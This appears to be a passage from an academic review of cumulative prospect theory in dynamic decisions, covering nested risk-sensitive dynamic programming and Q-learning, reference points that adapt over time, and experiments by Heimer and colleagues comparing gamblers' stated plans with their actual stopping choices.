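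Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-sensitive Markov control processes*, dropped convexity and homogeneity, because people are cautious in some situations and seek risk in others. For costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, their objective is

c₀ + αR[ c₁ + αR[ c₂ + … ] ]

where α is the discount factor and R is any one-step valuation that is monotone, satisfies translation and assigns zero to a cost of zero. They prove that dynamic programming minimises this objective and, if the process is stable enough, a long-run average version as well. But their translation condition still excludes an agent with loss aversion and a fixed reference point.

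Lin instead kept monotonicity and homogeneity and dropped the other two conditions, as did Lin and Marcus (2013), *Dynamic programming with non-convex risk-sensitive measures*. The one-step valuation is the CPT formula with a linear value function. Lin proves that the recursion gives an optimal policy over a fixed horizon if the model is suitably continuous and the rewards are bounded. For discounted problems with rewards of one sign, Lin proves that there is a unique bounded solution and an optimal policy that does not depend on the date. The proof also relies on the contraction condition, which Lin does not list, but this condition holds for rewards of one sign.

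These optimal policies can be randomised. In one example, a person who is not yet super-rich can take a normal job and move up one income class per period, as far as upper-middle, or start a business that makes them super-rich with probability 0.001 and otherwise poor. With β = 0.5, an agent that maximises expected reward never starts a business. The nested agent starts one with a probability of 0.86 to 0.88, depending on its class, unless it is already super-rich, in which case it never does. Lin presents this as an explanation of why people become entrepreneurs, but the weighting function in the example is

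w(p) = exp(−0.5 × (−ln p)^0.9)

This weighting turns a probability of 0.001 into a weight of 0.058 and a probability of 0.5 into a weight of 0.70. It overweights every probability below 0.999, so it describes someone who is optimistic in general, unlike the people in the 1992 experiments.

The agent randomises because Lin's operator combines the random choice of action and the transition that follows into one gamble. If the random choice were evaluated as a separate step, randomising could never help, because the value of that step would lie between the values of the two actions.

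### Learning nested values from experience

The methods so far require known transition probabilities. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the nested approach to Q-learning. They define the value of a gamble X as the number m for which

E[ u(X − m) ] = 0

where u is an increasing function with u(0) = 0. Outcomes above m count as gains and outcomes below it as losses. If u is a straight line, m is the mean. The learning rule needs only one change. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, the difference between what it receives plus what it now expects and what it expected before. The new rule moves the estimate in proportion to u(error). The estimates converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rates fall suitably and the slope of u stays between two positive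 bounds. A power function violates these bounds, so it has to be modified near zero and for large errors.

Shen and colleagues point out that a curved u also distorts probabilities, although the rule contains no weighting function. They consider a gamble that pays 1 or −1. One of their functions, which is convex for gains and concave for losses, treats a 10% chance of winning as 19% and a 90% chance as 68%, much like the 1992 weighting function. Their function with prospect theory's usual shape, concave for gains and convex for losses, has the opposite effect, treating the 10% chance as about 0.5%. They liken this second pattern to the 1992 weighting function for losses, but the two don't match because that function also inflates small probabilities.

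They tested the rule on 30 people who played 80 rounds of an investment game, with three linked decisions in each round. Investing heavily led to the most profitable states, and 17 people mostly did so. Six mostly followed the cautious path, which lost money on average. The new rule fitted their choices much better than ordinary Q-learning, scoring 500 points lower on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. A model that applied the curved function to rewards alone improved the score by only 23 points. For most people, the fitted u was concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones. The experiment therefore supports an S-shaped response to surprises, but not the overweighting of small probabilities that makes long shots attractive in CPT.

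Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, instead distort the future reward in the Q-learning update with a nonlinear function that exaggerates gains and understates losses relative to a reference point, the reverse of loss aversion. They study where the estimates settle using a limiting differential equation and the theory of monotone dynamical systems, in which raising one estimate never lowers another. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee a unique solution, as the coin example shows.

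### Splitting one lottery into stages

In the $3,000 game, the nested weight on the $4,000 prize is w⁺(0.25) × w⁺(0.8) = 0.18, compared with w⁺(0.2) = 0.26 when CPT values the whole return. The nested agent treats a 20% chance in two stages as it would treat a 9% chance in a single draw. More stages make the difference larger. The following table divides the same 20% chance of $4,000 into equally likely hurdles, using the 1992 medians:

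| Stages | Chance of passing each | Nested weight on the prize | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.261 | $868 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.155 | $481 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.070 | $194 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.015 | $33 |

The agent underweights the high chance of success at each hurdle, and the underweighting compounds across stages. As the number of stages grows, the value falls to zero.

This is a practical problem because modellers often choose the length of a step for convenience. In another of Lin's examples, a patient decides each month whether to wait or accept an organ transplant, and the recursion values life after the operation month by month. Lin uses w(p) = √p, and since √(pq) = √p × √q, dividing that life into months or years makes no difference.

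With the 1992 probability weighting function for gains, applying CPT at each step can give a much lower value than applying it once, and the result depends heavily on the length of the step. Suppose a person has a 0.1% chance of dying each month, and so a life expectancy of about 1,000 months. If each month of life is worth 1, applying CPT once to the length of life gives a value of roughly 1,200 months. Applying it at each step gives 123 months with yearly steps, 43 with monthly steps and about 11 with daily steps.

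### Gambling one coin toss at a time

In Barberis's casino every bet is a fair coin toss, so an agent with a deterministic plan only ever weights a probability of one half. If its value function is linear and it is ahead, it values a bet at

lower outcome + w⁺(½) × (higher outcome − lower outcome)

This is an expected value with a win probability of w⁺(½), or 0.42 with the 1992 function, so the agent behaves as if the coin were biased against it. Five wins in a row have a true probability of 0.031, but the agent gives them a weight of 0.42⁵ = 0.013, while CPT applied to the whole return gives them about 0.10. When the agent is behind, the bias is reversed. The worse outcome has a weight of w⁻(½) = 0.454, so the effective chance of winning is 0.546.

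Smaller bets strengthen both effects. Suppose a gambler who is ahead plans to play until winning another $19 or losing $1. The chance of winning the $19 is 5%, which would have a weight of 0.132 in a single lottery. The nested weight is 0.0006 with $1 bets and about 0.0000025 with 50-cent bets. Now suppose the gambler is $1 down and plans to play until breaking even or losing another $19. The 5% chance of the large loss would have a weight of 0.111 in a single lottery, but its nested weight is 0.005 with $1 bets.

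In the limit of many small steps, the nested agent gives no weight to the chance of a long shot paying off when it is ahead, and hardly any weight to danger when it is behind. The skewed lotteries that keep Ebert and Strack's naive gambler playing therefore don't appeal to the nested agent if it has to build them from coin tosses. A bet on a single roulette number still does, because the 1-in-37 chance is resolved in one step.

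The nested agent may still enter a casino that offers only coin tosses. In Barberis's main example, with α = 0.95, λ = 1.5 and a weighting parameter of 0.5, working backwards over five rounds gives the following plan. The agent leaves as soon as it is $10 ahead, or if it is level with one round left, and otherwise plays on. The recursion gives this evening a certainty equivalent of $1.23, so the agent enters and carries out its plan. The final results are:

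| Result | $10 | $0 | −$10 | −$30 | −$50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20/32 | 4/32 | 3/32 | 4/32 | 1/32 |

Applying the CPT formula once to this distribution gives a certainty equivalent of −$6.40, so a precommitted agent with the same parameters would rather stay out than follow this plan. The nested agent is time-consistent, but it optimizes a different objective from the CPT value of the whole return.

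### What counts as a gain at each step

A nested model needs a reference point for every one-step gamble, and the choice changes the results. The casino calculation measures gains and losses from the gambler's wealth on arrival, so the state must include accumulated winnings. Lin's discounted examples compare the sum of the reward and the discounted future value with a reference point of zero, so a disappointing outcome still counts as a gain if the future value is high enough. In the business example, all rewards are non-negative, so loss aversion would have no effect even if the model included it.

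Shen and colleagues use the agent's own valuation as the reference point in their learning rule, so any outcome better than expected counts as a gain. Adding a sure amount to every outcome then raises the valuation by the same amount, which makes the solution unique. But if a person expects to lose $100 and loses only $60, the rule counts that loss as a gain.

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) applies the CPT formula to costs but takes an ordinary expectation over the next state and action. Probability weighting therefore affects uncertainty about the immediate cost, but not uncertainty about where an action leads. In the $3,000 game, an agent using this method would use the unweighted probability of 0.25 for reaching the second stage.

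### Letting the weighting vary with time and state

The nested agent uses the same weighting function at every step. In *Time-consistent conditional expectation under probability distortion*, Ma, Wong and Zhang (2018) ask whether a function that changes from step to step could reproduce the original valuation of the whole return. They begin with two fair coin tosses, each moving a total up or down by 1, and a payoff that increases with the final total. The weighting function is w(p) = p².

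| Final total | Probability | Weight, whole return | Weight, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 8/16 | 6/16 |
| −2 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 9/16 |

The two methods agree on the best result, as they always do for a power function, but not on the others. To make them agree throughout, the second toss needs different weights after a win and after a loss:

after a win: w(¼) / w(½) = 1/4

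after a loss: [w(¾) − w(½)] / [1 − w(½)] = 5/12

The first toss keeps its weight of w(½) = 1/4. The middle result then gets 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 5/12 = 1/2, as required. Ma and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any number of steps on a tree where a rise followed by a fall leads to the same place as a fall followed by a rise. The adjusted weights are probabilities under a new measure, so averaging step by step again gives the overall average. Ma and colleagues also extend the result to continuous time for a class of random processes.

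With the 1992 function for gains, the weight on winning the second toss is 0.69 after a win and 0.25 after a loss. These adjusted weights make a long shot attractive again. In Barberis's example, a gambler who has won four times would weight a fifth win at w(1/32)/w(1/16) = 0.78 instead of 0.35, and would keep playing as planned. The adjusted weights still depend on the odds the gambler faced at the start, much as the choices of Machina's agent do.

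However, the construction covers only non-negative payoffs that rise with the final state. For falling payoffs, the two weights above swap, so no single adjustment works for both rising and falling payoffs. If the tree's branches cross, there is generally no consistent adjustment. Ma and colleagues also consider only how to value a given process, leaving the agent's choices to later work. If the gambler changes the plan for when to stop, the distribution of results changes, and the weights would have to change too. The method therefore does not yet provide a Bellman recursion for choosing among plans.

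Letting the weighting vary with time alone may not be enough to make it consistent. Ma and colleagues cite a result by He, Strub and Zariphopoulou that, in an investment problem, such a weighting can be consistent only if it belongs to a family introduced by Wang or if the agent holds no risky assets. Wang's functions have the form N(N⁻¹(p) + c), where N is the cumulative normal distribution. They inflate all probabilities or deflate all of them, depending on the sign of c, so they cannot overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

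### Choosing between the two objectives

Under the nested objective, the agent does what it planned, and with finitely many states and actions the computation is not much harder than for expected reward. An observer who knows the state, the remaining time and the recursion can predict the agent's action, or at least its probability, without knowing which prizes the agent missed earlier. But this consistency depends on a fixed endpoint. Cohen and Elliott show that even a recursive valuation becomes inconsistent if the agent always looks a fixed distance ahead, as when an investor values a portfolio at a date one year away and moves that date forward every day.

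The nested objective is harder to defend as a model of people. *Probabilistically distorted risk-sensitive infinite-horizon dynamic programming* (2018) recommends it for human decisions because of the substantial evidence for CPT. But the 1992 evidence comes from single gambles and does not show that people reapply the formula at every stage. A gambler with the nested objective also does not plan to quit early after losses and then keep gambling, the pattern that makes CPT informative about casinos.

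Some features of prospect theory may arise without a special objective. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) obtains an S-shaped state value and a form of loss aversion from ordinary expected-reward maximisation when some states are catastrophic and end the process. An ordinary Q-learning agent that did not know the transition probabilities reproduced both.

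The nested objective is most plausible when the steps are real events, such as an annual bonus or a single spin of a roulette wheel. If the steps are only a simulator's time steps, their length helps determine the agent's preferences, so halving it to make the simulation more accurate also changes how much risk the agent will take.

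## Reference points that move

The changes of plan described so far come from probability weighting, with a fixed reference point. But people get used to what they have, and money that felt like a gain yesterday may feel normal today. An agent whose reference point moves like this can abandon its plan even without probability weighting.

### A reversal with plain probabilities

Suppose an agent must first bet $100 on a fair coin toss. It may then take or refuse a second bet, with equal chances of winning $200 or losing $100. The agent has the 1992 value function but does not distort probabilities, so w(p) = p. Before the toss, it plans for both results and measures gains and losses from its starting wealth. After the toss, it uses its new wealth as the reference point.

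| First toss | Refuse, as planned for | Accept, as planned for | Plan | Refuse, after reset | Accept, after reset | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $100 | 57.5 | 75.7 | Accept | 0 | −11.8 | Refuse |
| Lost $100 | −129.5 | −90.4 | Accept | 0 | −11.8 | Refuse |

The agent plans to take the second bet regardless of how the first turns out, but refuses it after either outcome. When it made the plan, losing the second bet after winning the first only meant returning to zero. After the reset, losing the same $100 puts the agent below its reference point, and loss aversion applies in full. If the agent lost the first bet, the reset removes the chance to win back a loss, because the agent no longer counts the $100 as lost. Measured from the original reference point, what the agent ends up doing is worth −36.0, while the original plan was worth −7.4.

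### Four kinds of reference point

Whether a moving reference point causes inconsistency depends on what moves it and on what the agent expects. The table assumes plain probabilities throughout.

| Reference point | Does the agent keep to its best plan? |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes, if the state includes accumulated reward |
| Moves by a rule the agent foresees and accepts | Yes, if the state also includes the reference point |
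| Moves without the agent foreseeing it | Not in general |
| Formed from the agent's own expectations | Not always, even if the agent foresees everything |

With a foreseen rule, the agent judges its final result against the reference point it will have at the end. Let z be accumulated reward, R the reference point and f the rule that updates it. The recursion is then

Uₜ(s, z, R) = maxₐ E[ Uₜ₊₁(s′, z + r, f(R, z + r)) ]

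with U(s, z, R) = v(z − R) at the end. Every self uses the same final score, so no later self has a reason to change the plan. In the coin example, the agent would plan from the start to refuse the second bet. If the rule uses more of the past than the old reference point and present wealth, such as the highest wealth so far, the state must include that too.

To be time consistent, an agent must evaluate its later choices by the reference point it will have when it makes them. Knowing that the reference point will move is not enough, because the agent might still care today about gains and losses measured from its current reference point. It would then predict that it will refuse the second bet and would want to prevent this, as a sophisticated agent does.

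Under that standard, an agent can refuse an excellent bet because it foresees that it will get used to the winnings. Suppose the reference point rises with every gain but stays put after a loss, and the agent has a single early bet with equal chances of winning $1,000 or losing $100. If it wins, its reference point rises by $1,000 and its final score is zero. If it loses, its score is −129.5. The agent therefore refuses the bet.

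### Investors who get used to gains and losses

*Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2015) models an investor whose reference point shifts with earlier gains and losses. In this model, the optimal holding of shares follows an asymmetric V shape. It is lowest when earlier results leave the investor near the reference point, and higher when the investor is well ahead or well behind. How steeply the two arms rise depends directly on how strongly the reference point responds to past results.

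A one-period example produces the same shape. Suppose the value function is linear with a loss aversion of 2.25, and a share is equally likely to rise by 20% or fall by 10%. An investor who is $100 above their reference point buys $1,000 of shares, since a 10% fall would then bring them back to it. Any further purchase would risk a loss, and each extra dollar of shares would add 0.10 to the expected value through the possible rise but subtract 0.1125 through the possible fall. An investor who is $100 below their reference point buys $500 of shares, just enough for a 20% rise to recover the shortfall.

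Now let the reference point move part of the way towards current wealth before the investor buys:

| Movement of the reference point | Shares held after a $100 gain | Shares held after a $100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $500 |
| Half of the way after either | $500 | $250 |
| Three quarters after a gain, one quarter after a loss | $250 | $375 |

In the first two rows, the investor takes more risk after a gain, which economists call the house-money effect. In the last row, the investor takes more risk after a loss. This resembles the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell winning shares sooner than losing ones. An investor who did not foresee that the reference point would move would have planned the holdings in the first row and then bought those in another row.

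Equal adjustment after gains and losses cannot produce the last pattern in this example, because it shrinks both holdings by the same proportion. *Reference Points Driven Investors' Demand, Disposition Effect and Momentum in Stock Returns* (De Giorgi, Kachel and Leitner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of a whole market whose investors have CPT preferences and a reference point that moves randomly. In that model, the disposition effect requires asymmetric adjustment. The extra return that shares earn over safe assets also reflects how investors expect their reference points to move. De Giorgi and colleagues find evidence that the same conditions help explain momentum and short-term reversals in share prices, though it bears only indirectly on what individual investors treat as a loss.

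The asymmetry has some experimental support. He and Yang (2018), in *Realization utility with adaptive reference points*, cite studies in which investors' reference points adapted more to a gain than to a comparable loss. But the condition that De Giorgi and colleagues derive is not general, because Barberis's naive gambler, whose reference point never moves, also quits early when ahead and stays too long when behind.

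### Failing to foresee the update

Strub and Li (2020) write in *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point Leads to Time-Inconsistent Investment* that earlier work on portfolios with a moving reference point assumed that investors foresee the movement. They compared loss-averse investors who foresee it with those who do not, in a model with trading at discrete dates. A summary from Strub's university, SUSTech (2020), lists the five strategies they simulated. In one, the investor fixes a plan at the start. The other four combine an investor who does or does not foresee the updates with a recursive or non-recursive updating rule. A recursive rule computes each new reference point from the previous one, whereas a non-recursive rule computes it directly from earlier outcomes.

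When trading was frequent, only the investor who failed to foresee a non-recursive update of the reference point kept holding risky assets for the whole period. The other four soon put everything into the safe asset and left it there. Strub and Li conclude that only the combination of non-recursive updating and failure to foresee it predicts realistic behaviour. *Multi-period investment strategies under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2016) adds that this combination also produces the disposition effect.

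The simulations are a reason to take unforeseen updating seriously, but they do not establish that real investors fail to foresee the updating. Strub and Li chose the one of five models in which the investor keeps investing, and real investors may keep investing for reasons that none of the five includes.

### Plans that create their own reference point

People also compare results with what they expected. Someone who expected a $1,000 bonus may see a $600 bonus as a loss. If the expectation comes from the person's own plan, changing the plan changes the reference point. Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues (2023) study an investor whose choice of payoff determines both the result and the reference point.

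Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, developed the general theory for decisions over time. In each period, a person gets ordinary utility from consumption and feels gains and losses when beliefs about present or future consumption change. Bad news hurts λ times as much as equally good news pleases, where λ is greater than 1. News about current consumption has a weight of 1, and news about later consumption has a weight γ of at most 1. The model does not apply probability weighting.

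In this theory, a person's expectations must come from a credible plan, one that someone who expects to follow it will still want to follow when the time comes. A person therefore can't expect something just because it would be pleasant to expect. Working backwards identifies the credible plans, and there may be several. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person picks the best of them, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium.

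For example, suppose someone has $1,400 to spend over two months, with no interest. Let the utility of consuming c be log c, let λ = 2 and γ = 1/4, and give gains and losses the same weight as ordinary utility. The best plan is to spend $700 each month. But once the person expects this, spending an extra dollar in the first month has the following effects:

benefit now: (1 + 1)/700 = 2/700

cost next month: (1 + ¼ × 2)/700 = 1.5/700

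An extra dollar spent in the first month brings ordinary utility and a pleasant surprise. The person anticipates next month's loss but has not yet experienced it, so it hurts less. The person therefore overspends, and the plan to split the money evenly is not credible. The incentive to overspend disappears when the first month's spending reaches $800, because the marginal value of a dollar is then the same in both months (2/800 = 1.5/600).

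Every plan to spend between $800 and about $988 in the first month is credible. If the plan is to spend more than that, the person would rather cut back, even though cutting back feels like a loss. The preferred personal equilibrium is $800 and then $600, the credible plan closest to an even split. Because the person expects to spend the $800, it brings no pleasant surprise, and the uneven split is worth only as much as $1,386 divided evenly.

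Kőszegi and Rabin call this a beliefs-based time inconsistency, although the person's preferences are the same at every date. When making the plan, the person knows that it will shape their expectations, but in the first month they take those expectations as given. A binding commitment to the even split would remove the problem, but adding the reference point to the state does not, because no rule based on past events determines the reference point.

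In general, the even split is credible only if γ is at least 1/λ. With γ = 3/4, spending the extra dollar would cost 2.5/700 and bring only 2/700, so the person would keep to the plan. Uncertainty can undo this. Suppose the person's wealth could fall anywhere in a wide range and turns out, at the start of the first month, to be $1,400, the median. Half of the spending levels the person had thought possible are now higher than actual spending and half are lower. An extra dollar reduces a loss compared with the higher levels and adds to a gain compared with the lower ones, so the average weight on it is 1.5 in either month. The balance is then

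(1 + 1.5)/c₁ = (1 + ¾ × 1.5)/c₂

which gives about $757 in the first month and $643 in the second. A definite figure had worked as a commitment device, since spending more meant a clear loss later. Without one, the person overspends. In Pagel's life-cycle model, the same kind of preference leads people to save cautiously when young and overconsume later, so that their consumption declines towards the end of life.

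### Telling the two sources apart

Probability weighting changes an agent's plan when uncertainty resolves, while a reference point that follows past outcomes does so when the agent's wealth changes. A casino bet resolves uncertainty and changes wealth at the same time, but one can separate the two effects.

| What happens before the choice | Weighting with a fixed reference point | Unforeseen reset with plain probabilities |
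|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty resolves and no money changes hands, as in the $3,000 game | Plan can reverse | Plan holds |
| A sure $100 gain or loss arrives, as announced in advance | Plan holds | Plan can reverse |

The second row uses the bet that wins $200 or loses $100, but replaces the first coin toss with a certain payment. The bet's odds, and therefore its weights, are the same when the agent plans and when it chooses. With the 1992 weights and a fixed reference point, the agent accepts at both times. An agent that resets its reference point after the payment plans to accept and then refuses.

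These tests are less clear for reference points based on expectations. Reaching the second stage of the $3,000 game may raise the agent's expectations without any payment, while an announced payment may already be included in them.

In a casino, the most useful evidence comes from comparing a gambler's plan with what the gambler then does. Probability weighting with a fixed reference point can make a gambler plan to quit after losses, but then quit after gains and keep playing after losses. A gambler whose reference point resets fully after every bet faces the same choice after a win as after a loss if the same bets remain. Without probability weighting, this gambler also has little reason to plan to quit early after losses in order to get a small chance of a large gain. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found that people planned to quit after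 losses but then quit after gains, and concluded that unforeseen updating of the reference point does not explain their data. A model in which people judge each new bet separately from earlier results does not explain the data either.

This conflicts with Strub and Li's conclusion less than it seems. Heimer and colleagues' experiments used fair bets, whereas Strub and Li asked what keeps investors in risky assets. Both mechanisms can produce the disposition effect, so researchers cannot tell them apart from sales records alone. People may also reset only at certain moments, such as when they realise a loss instead of seeing one on paper.

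In *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, Barkan and Busemeyer (2003) asked people to plan whether to take a second gamble, then to decide again after playing the first. After gains, people rejected gambles they had planned to accept, and after losses they accepted gambles they had planned to reject. A shifting reference point fitted these reversals better than a change in subjective probability, although the subjective-probability model they tested did not use CPT's weighting function.

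People may also plan as if their reference point will move, and then find that it has not. Barkan, Danziger and colleagues, in *Framing reference points*, describe a common explanation in which people ignore the earlier result when planning but include it when they choose. With the $200-or-$100 bet, the agent in the coin example would then plan to refuse after a loss but end up accepting, the reverse of what a reset predicts.

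Any such test also has to estimate loss aversion. *How Endogenization of the Reference Point Affects Loss Aversion* argues that a person's loss aversion is difficult to identify separately from their reference point. Someone who seems only mildly loss-averse may instead have a reference point that partly adapts to the choice.

### Why resetting does not stop the naive gambler

Ebert and Strack's never-stopping theorem implies that a gambler with strong enough probability weighting never stops, even one who accepts each loss and starts afresh. The reference point may follow any path that depends on the past, provided that the gambler treats it as constant when making each decision.

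The theorem allows the reference point to move because it requires only one attractive small lottery at a time. After the reference point moves, the agent looks for another lottery from its new position. A gambler who resets the reference point after every move is always at that point, where lotteries are least attractive. With linear value and the 1992 probability weights, this gambler still accepts the 19-to-1 lottery. With unweighted probabilities, the same gambler would refuse every fair bet.

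Ebert and Strack exclude reference points based on expectations, because these depend on what the agent will do later. If they were allowed, planning to take a lottery would change the reference point against which the agent judges both the lottery and stopping, so the comparison used in their proof would no longer apply.

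## Evidence from experiments and trading records

Barberis predicted that naive gamblers with strong probability weighting would plan to quit after losses, but would actually quit after gains and keep playing after losses. Ordinary trading records cannot be used to test this because they show what people did but not what they had planned. Many investors sell winning stocks sooner than losing ones (the disposition effect), but they may have planned to do so from the start.

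Heimer and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2025) obtained data from a broker that required its clients to state a plan for every trade. They also ran experiments with 2,621 people to settle questions that the trading data left open. The figures below come from their 2023 working paper, which has the same abstract.

### Traders who had to state a plan

The broker's data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries from June 2013 to August 2015. Most trades were bets on exchange rates with a large amount of borrowed money, and half of the positions lasted 3.6 hours or less. To open a position, a trader had to set a gain limit and a loss limit, and the broker would automatically close the position if it reached either one. The trader could later move either limit or close the position by hand.

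Heimer and colleagues call a plan loss-exit if the loss limit is closer to the opening price than the gain limit, and gain-exit if the gain limit is closer. Of the traders, 46% chose loss-exit plans most often and 32% chose gain-exit plans most often. The other 22% mostly kept the broker's default of equal distances. The difference is smaller across positions, of which 39% began with a loss-exit plan and 34% with a gain-exit plan.

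Traders often changed these plans. When a position was losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. After adjusting for leverage, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points further away than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 percentage points further away than the gain limit.

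These changes also turned the skewness of returns from positive to negative. Skewness was 0.3 in a simulation where traders kept their original limits, and −3.29 in their actual returns. Traders closed fewer than 40% of positions at a loss, but these losses were much larger than the gains. The change of sign matters more than the size of the difference, because the simulation allowed each position only two possible results and drew every price movement independently.

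The trading data show that people departed from their plans, but not that their preferences were inconsistent. Traders may have set their limits carelessly because they knew they could change them. They may also have learned something about where the price was heading. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that such learning is a serious problem for studies that ask about preferences, let people receive information and then ask again. If preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it, such a study can reject time consistency only if the later ranking of two options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Researchers rarely observe this. Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by telling people the exact odds and asking for a plan that covers every result.

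### An experiment with binding plans

In the main experiment, 295 people could bet 50 cents on a fair coin toss, which either doubled the money or lost it. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could take a single bet. Another received $13 and could take up to 26 bets, deciding after each one whether to continue. The third had the same money and number of bets, but first set a gain limit and a loss limit that would stop the game automatically. Heimer and colleagues chose 26 rounds because, in their simulations, a CPT agent with typical parameters starts betting only if at least that many rounds are available.

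Among people who entered with a binding plan, 84.0% had chosen a loss-exit plan and 7.4% a gain-exit plan. Their average gain limit was $7.99 and their average loss limit was $4.20. With limits of $8 and $4, a player would play all 26 rounds in most games. The player would reach the loss limit in about 12% of games and the gain limit in about one in 660.

To compare plans with behaviour, Heimer and colleagues measured how the result of the first bet affected the chance of still playing later. Chance alone decides that result, so a difference between first-round winners and losers is an effect of winning or losing. Total winnings after ten rounds would be a worse basis for comparison because they also depend on who chose to keep playing. The table gives the share of first-round winners still playing minus the share of first-round losers still playing, in percentage points.

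| Round | Binding plans | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.2 | −18.9 |
| 3 | +12.2 | −26.9 |
| 4 | +10.9 | −27.3 |
| 5 | +8.6 | −20.5 |
| 6 | +7.5 | −25.6 |
| 7 | +8.6 | −11.4 |

Players who decided as they went were 19 percentage points more likely to continue after a first loss than after a first gain, and the gap exceeded 20 points over the next four rounds. It then shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Plans instead favoured continuing after a gain, but by a smaller margin, which was indistinguishable from zero in round 2. Most of the reversal therefore comes from what players did after losing or winning, and less from how strongly they had planned to continue after a win.

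The final results show the same pattern. The binding plans implied a skewness of about 0.25, while actual play produced negative skewness that was only marginally significant. A repetition with 10-cent bets gave similar results. At the first decision after the opening bet, the gap was +9.5 points in the plans and −20.5 in actual play.

### Who entered, and why it matters

Only 82% of the group without a plan took the first bet, compared with 95% of the group with binding limits, so the people who played may have differed between the groups. To allow for this, Heimer and colleagues assumed that everyone in the first group who stayed out would have chosen a loss-exit plan, and randomly removed loss-exit planners from the second group until the numbers matched. The skewness of the plans fell only to 0.233, and the difference from actual play remained significant. This test is demanding but not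 quite the worst case, which would have removed the planners with the most skewed plans.

The entry rates are also evidence about why people gamble. Heimer and colleagues measured them in several versions of the experiment:

| Version | One bet | Up to 26 bets | With binding limits | With non-binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-cent bets | 61% | 82% | 95% | – |
| 10-cent bets | 68% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
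| 10-cent bets, no money handed out first | 39% | 67% | 79% | – |

People were more willing to start when they could take many bets, as CPT predicts for agents who use the extra rounds to create positive skew. But a CPT agent with the 1992 median parameters refuses a single fair bet, whereas 61% of people accepted one, partly because they were gambling with money the experimenters had just given them. When the same people instead chose between a sure 10 cents and an equal chance of 20 cents or nothing, acceptance fell from 56% to 24%. The differences between the groups persisted after this change, so they are more reliable evidence than the overall level of risk-taking.

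To test whether skewness itself attracts people, Heimer and colleagues offered 148 other participants a single choice. They could keep $3, take a gamble paying $6 with 40% probability and $1 otherwise, or take one paying $5 with 60% probability and nothing otherwise. The two gambles have the same mean and variance but opposite skewness. About 76% of participants gambled, and 77% of those chose the first gamble, which is positively skewed. A CPT agent with the 1992 median parameters also prefers the first gamble to the second, but unlike most participants, it would rather keep the $3, whether it measures gains and losses from $3 or from zero.

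### Explanations that Heimer and colleagues reject

Myopic loss aversion may explain why people accept a series of bets but refuse a single one. People who judge an investment over short periods see more losses and take less risk than people who judge it over long ones. This effect is well supported, as Goossens and Zeisberger (2025) found it in every condition of a replication study. But myopic loss aversion makes repetition attractive only when the bets have a positive expected value, so that an overall loss becomes less likely over many rounds, whereas in Heimer and colleagues' experiment the bets were fair and players saw the result of each one.

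Telling players that their average winnings would be zero under any limits left the entry rate almost unchanged, at 95.7% compared with 95.4%, so a belief that a clever stopping rule would raise average winnings does not seem to explain why they entered. Planning did not make the task seem simpler either. If anything, participants rated the version with limits as more complex. Overconfidence remains a possible explanation for the trading data because nobody recorded what the traders believed.

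Heimer and colleagues also simulated several formal theories. Under expected utility, an agent that refuses one fair bet also refuses a sequence of them. Agents with hyperbolic discounting also stay out, and if forced to enter, they plan to leave as soon as possible. Rank-dependent utility without a reference point predicts loss-exit plans, but agents that abandon them usually play to the end whether they are winning or losing. CPT with a reference point fixed until the end of the game fitted the whole pattern best, ahead of a version in which the reference point resets without the agent foreseeing it.

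This does not settle which of the two choices people should regard as a mistake. In a further experiment, 160 people learned the result of their first bet and then set limits on their total gain and loss. Whether they had won or lost, their gain limits averaged more than twice their loss limits. Heimer and colleagues infer that the original plans reflect what people want and that chasing losses is an error. But these limits were binding, and ordinary players had no such commitment, so the experiment does not separate the effect of thinking about total results from the effect of being able to commit.

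### Limits that people can ignore

Because only sophisticated agents value commitment, the 13-point rise in entry with binding limits suggests that some people foresee their own behaviour. The entry rate was equally high when people set their limits after deciding whether to enter, so they were not simply entering to avoid wasting the effort of planning. In Heimer and colleagues' simulations, sophisticated agents would pay up to 1.66 times the stake in a single round for commitment, equivalent to 83 cents in the main experiment.

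They then tested whether people can tell an effective commitment from an ineffective one. Participants set their limits before learning whether the limits would bind, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. After they learned which rule applied, 93.5% of those with binding limits and 92.6% of those with non-binding limits entered, compared with 85.0% of participants without limits. Yet 80.7% of people who reached a non-binding limit continued, and more than half of those who reached a non-binding loss limit kept overriding it until the last round.

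A fully sophisticated agent would treat a limit that it expects to override as no limit. The difference between the two kinds of limit, which was less than one point, is therefore a better measure of full sophistication than the 13 points. Many people seem to know that they need a limit but overestimate how well an optional one will restrain them. Heimer and colleagues call this an illusion of commitment. They warn that a European rule requiring firms to tell clients when a portfolio has lost 10% could likewise encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

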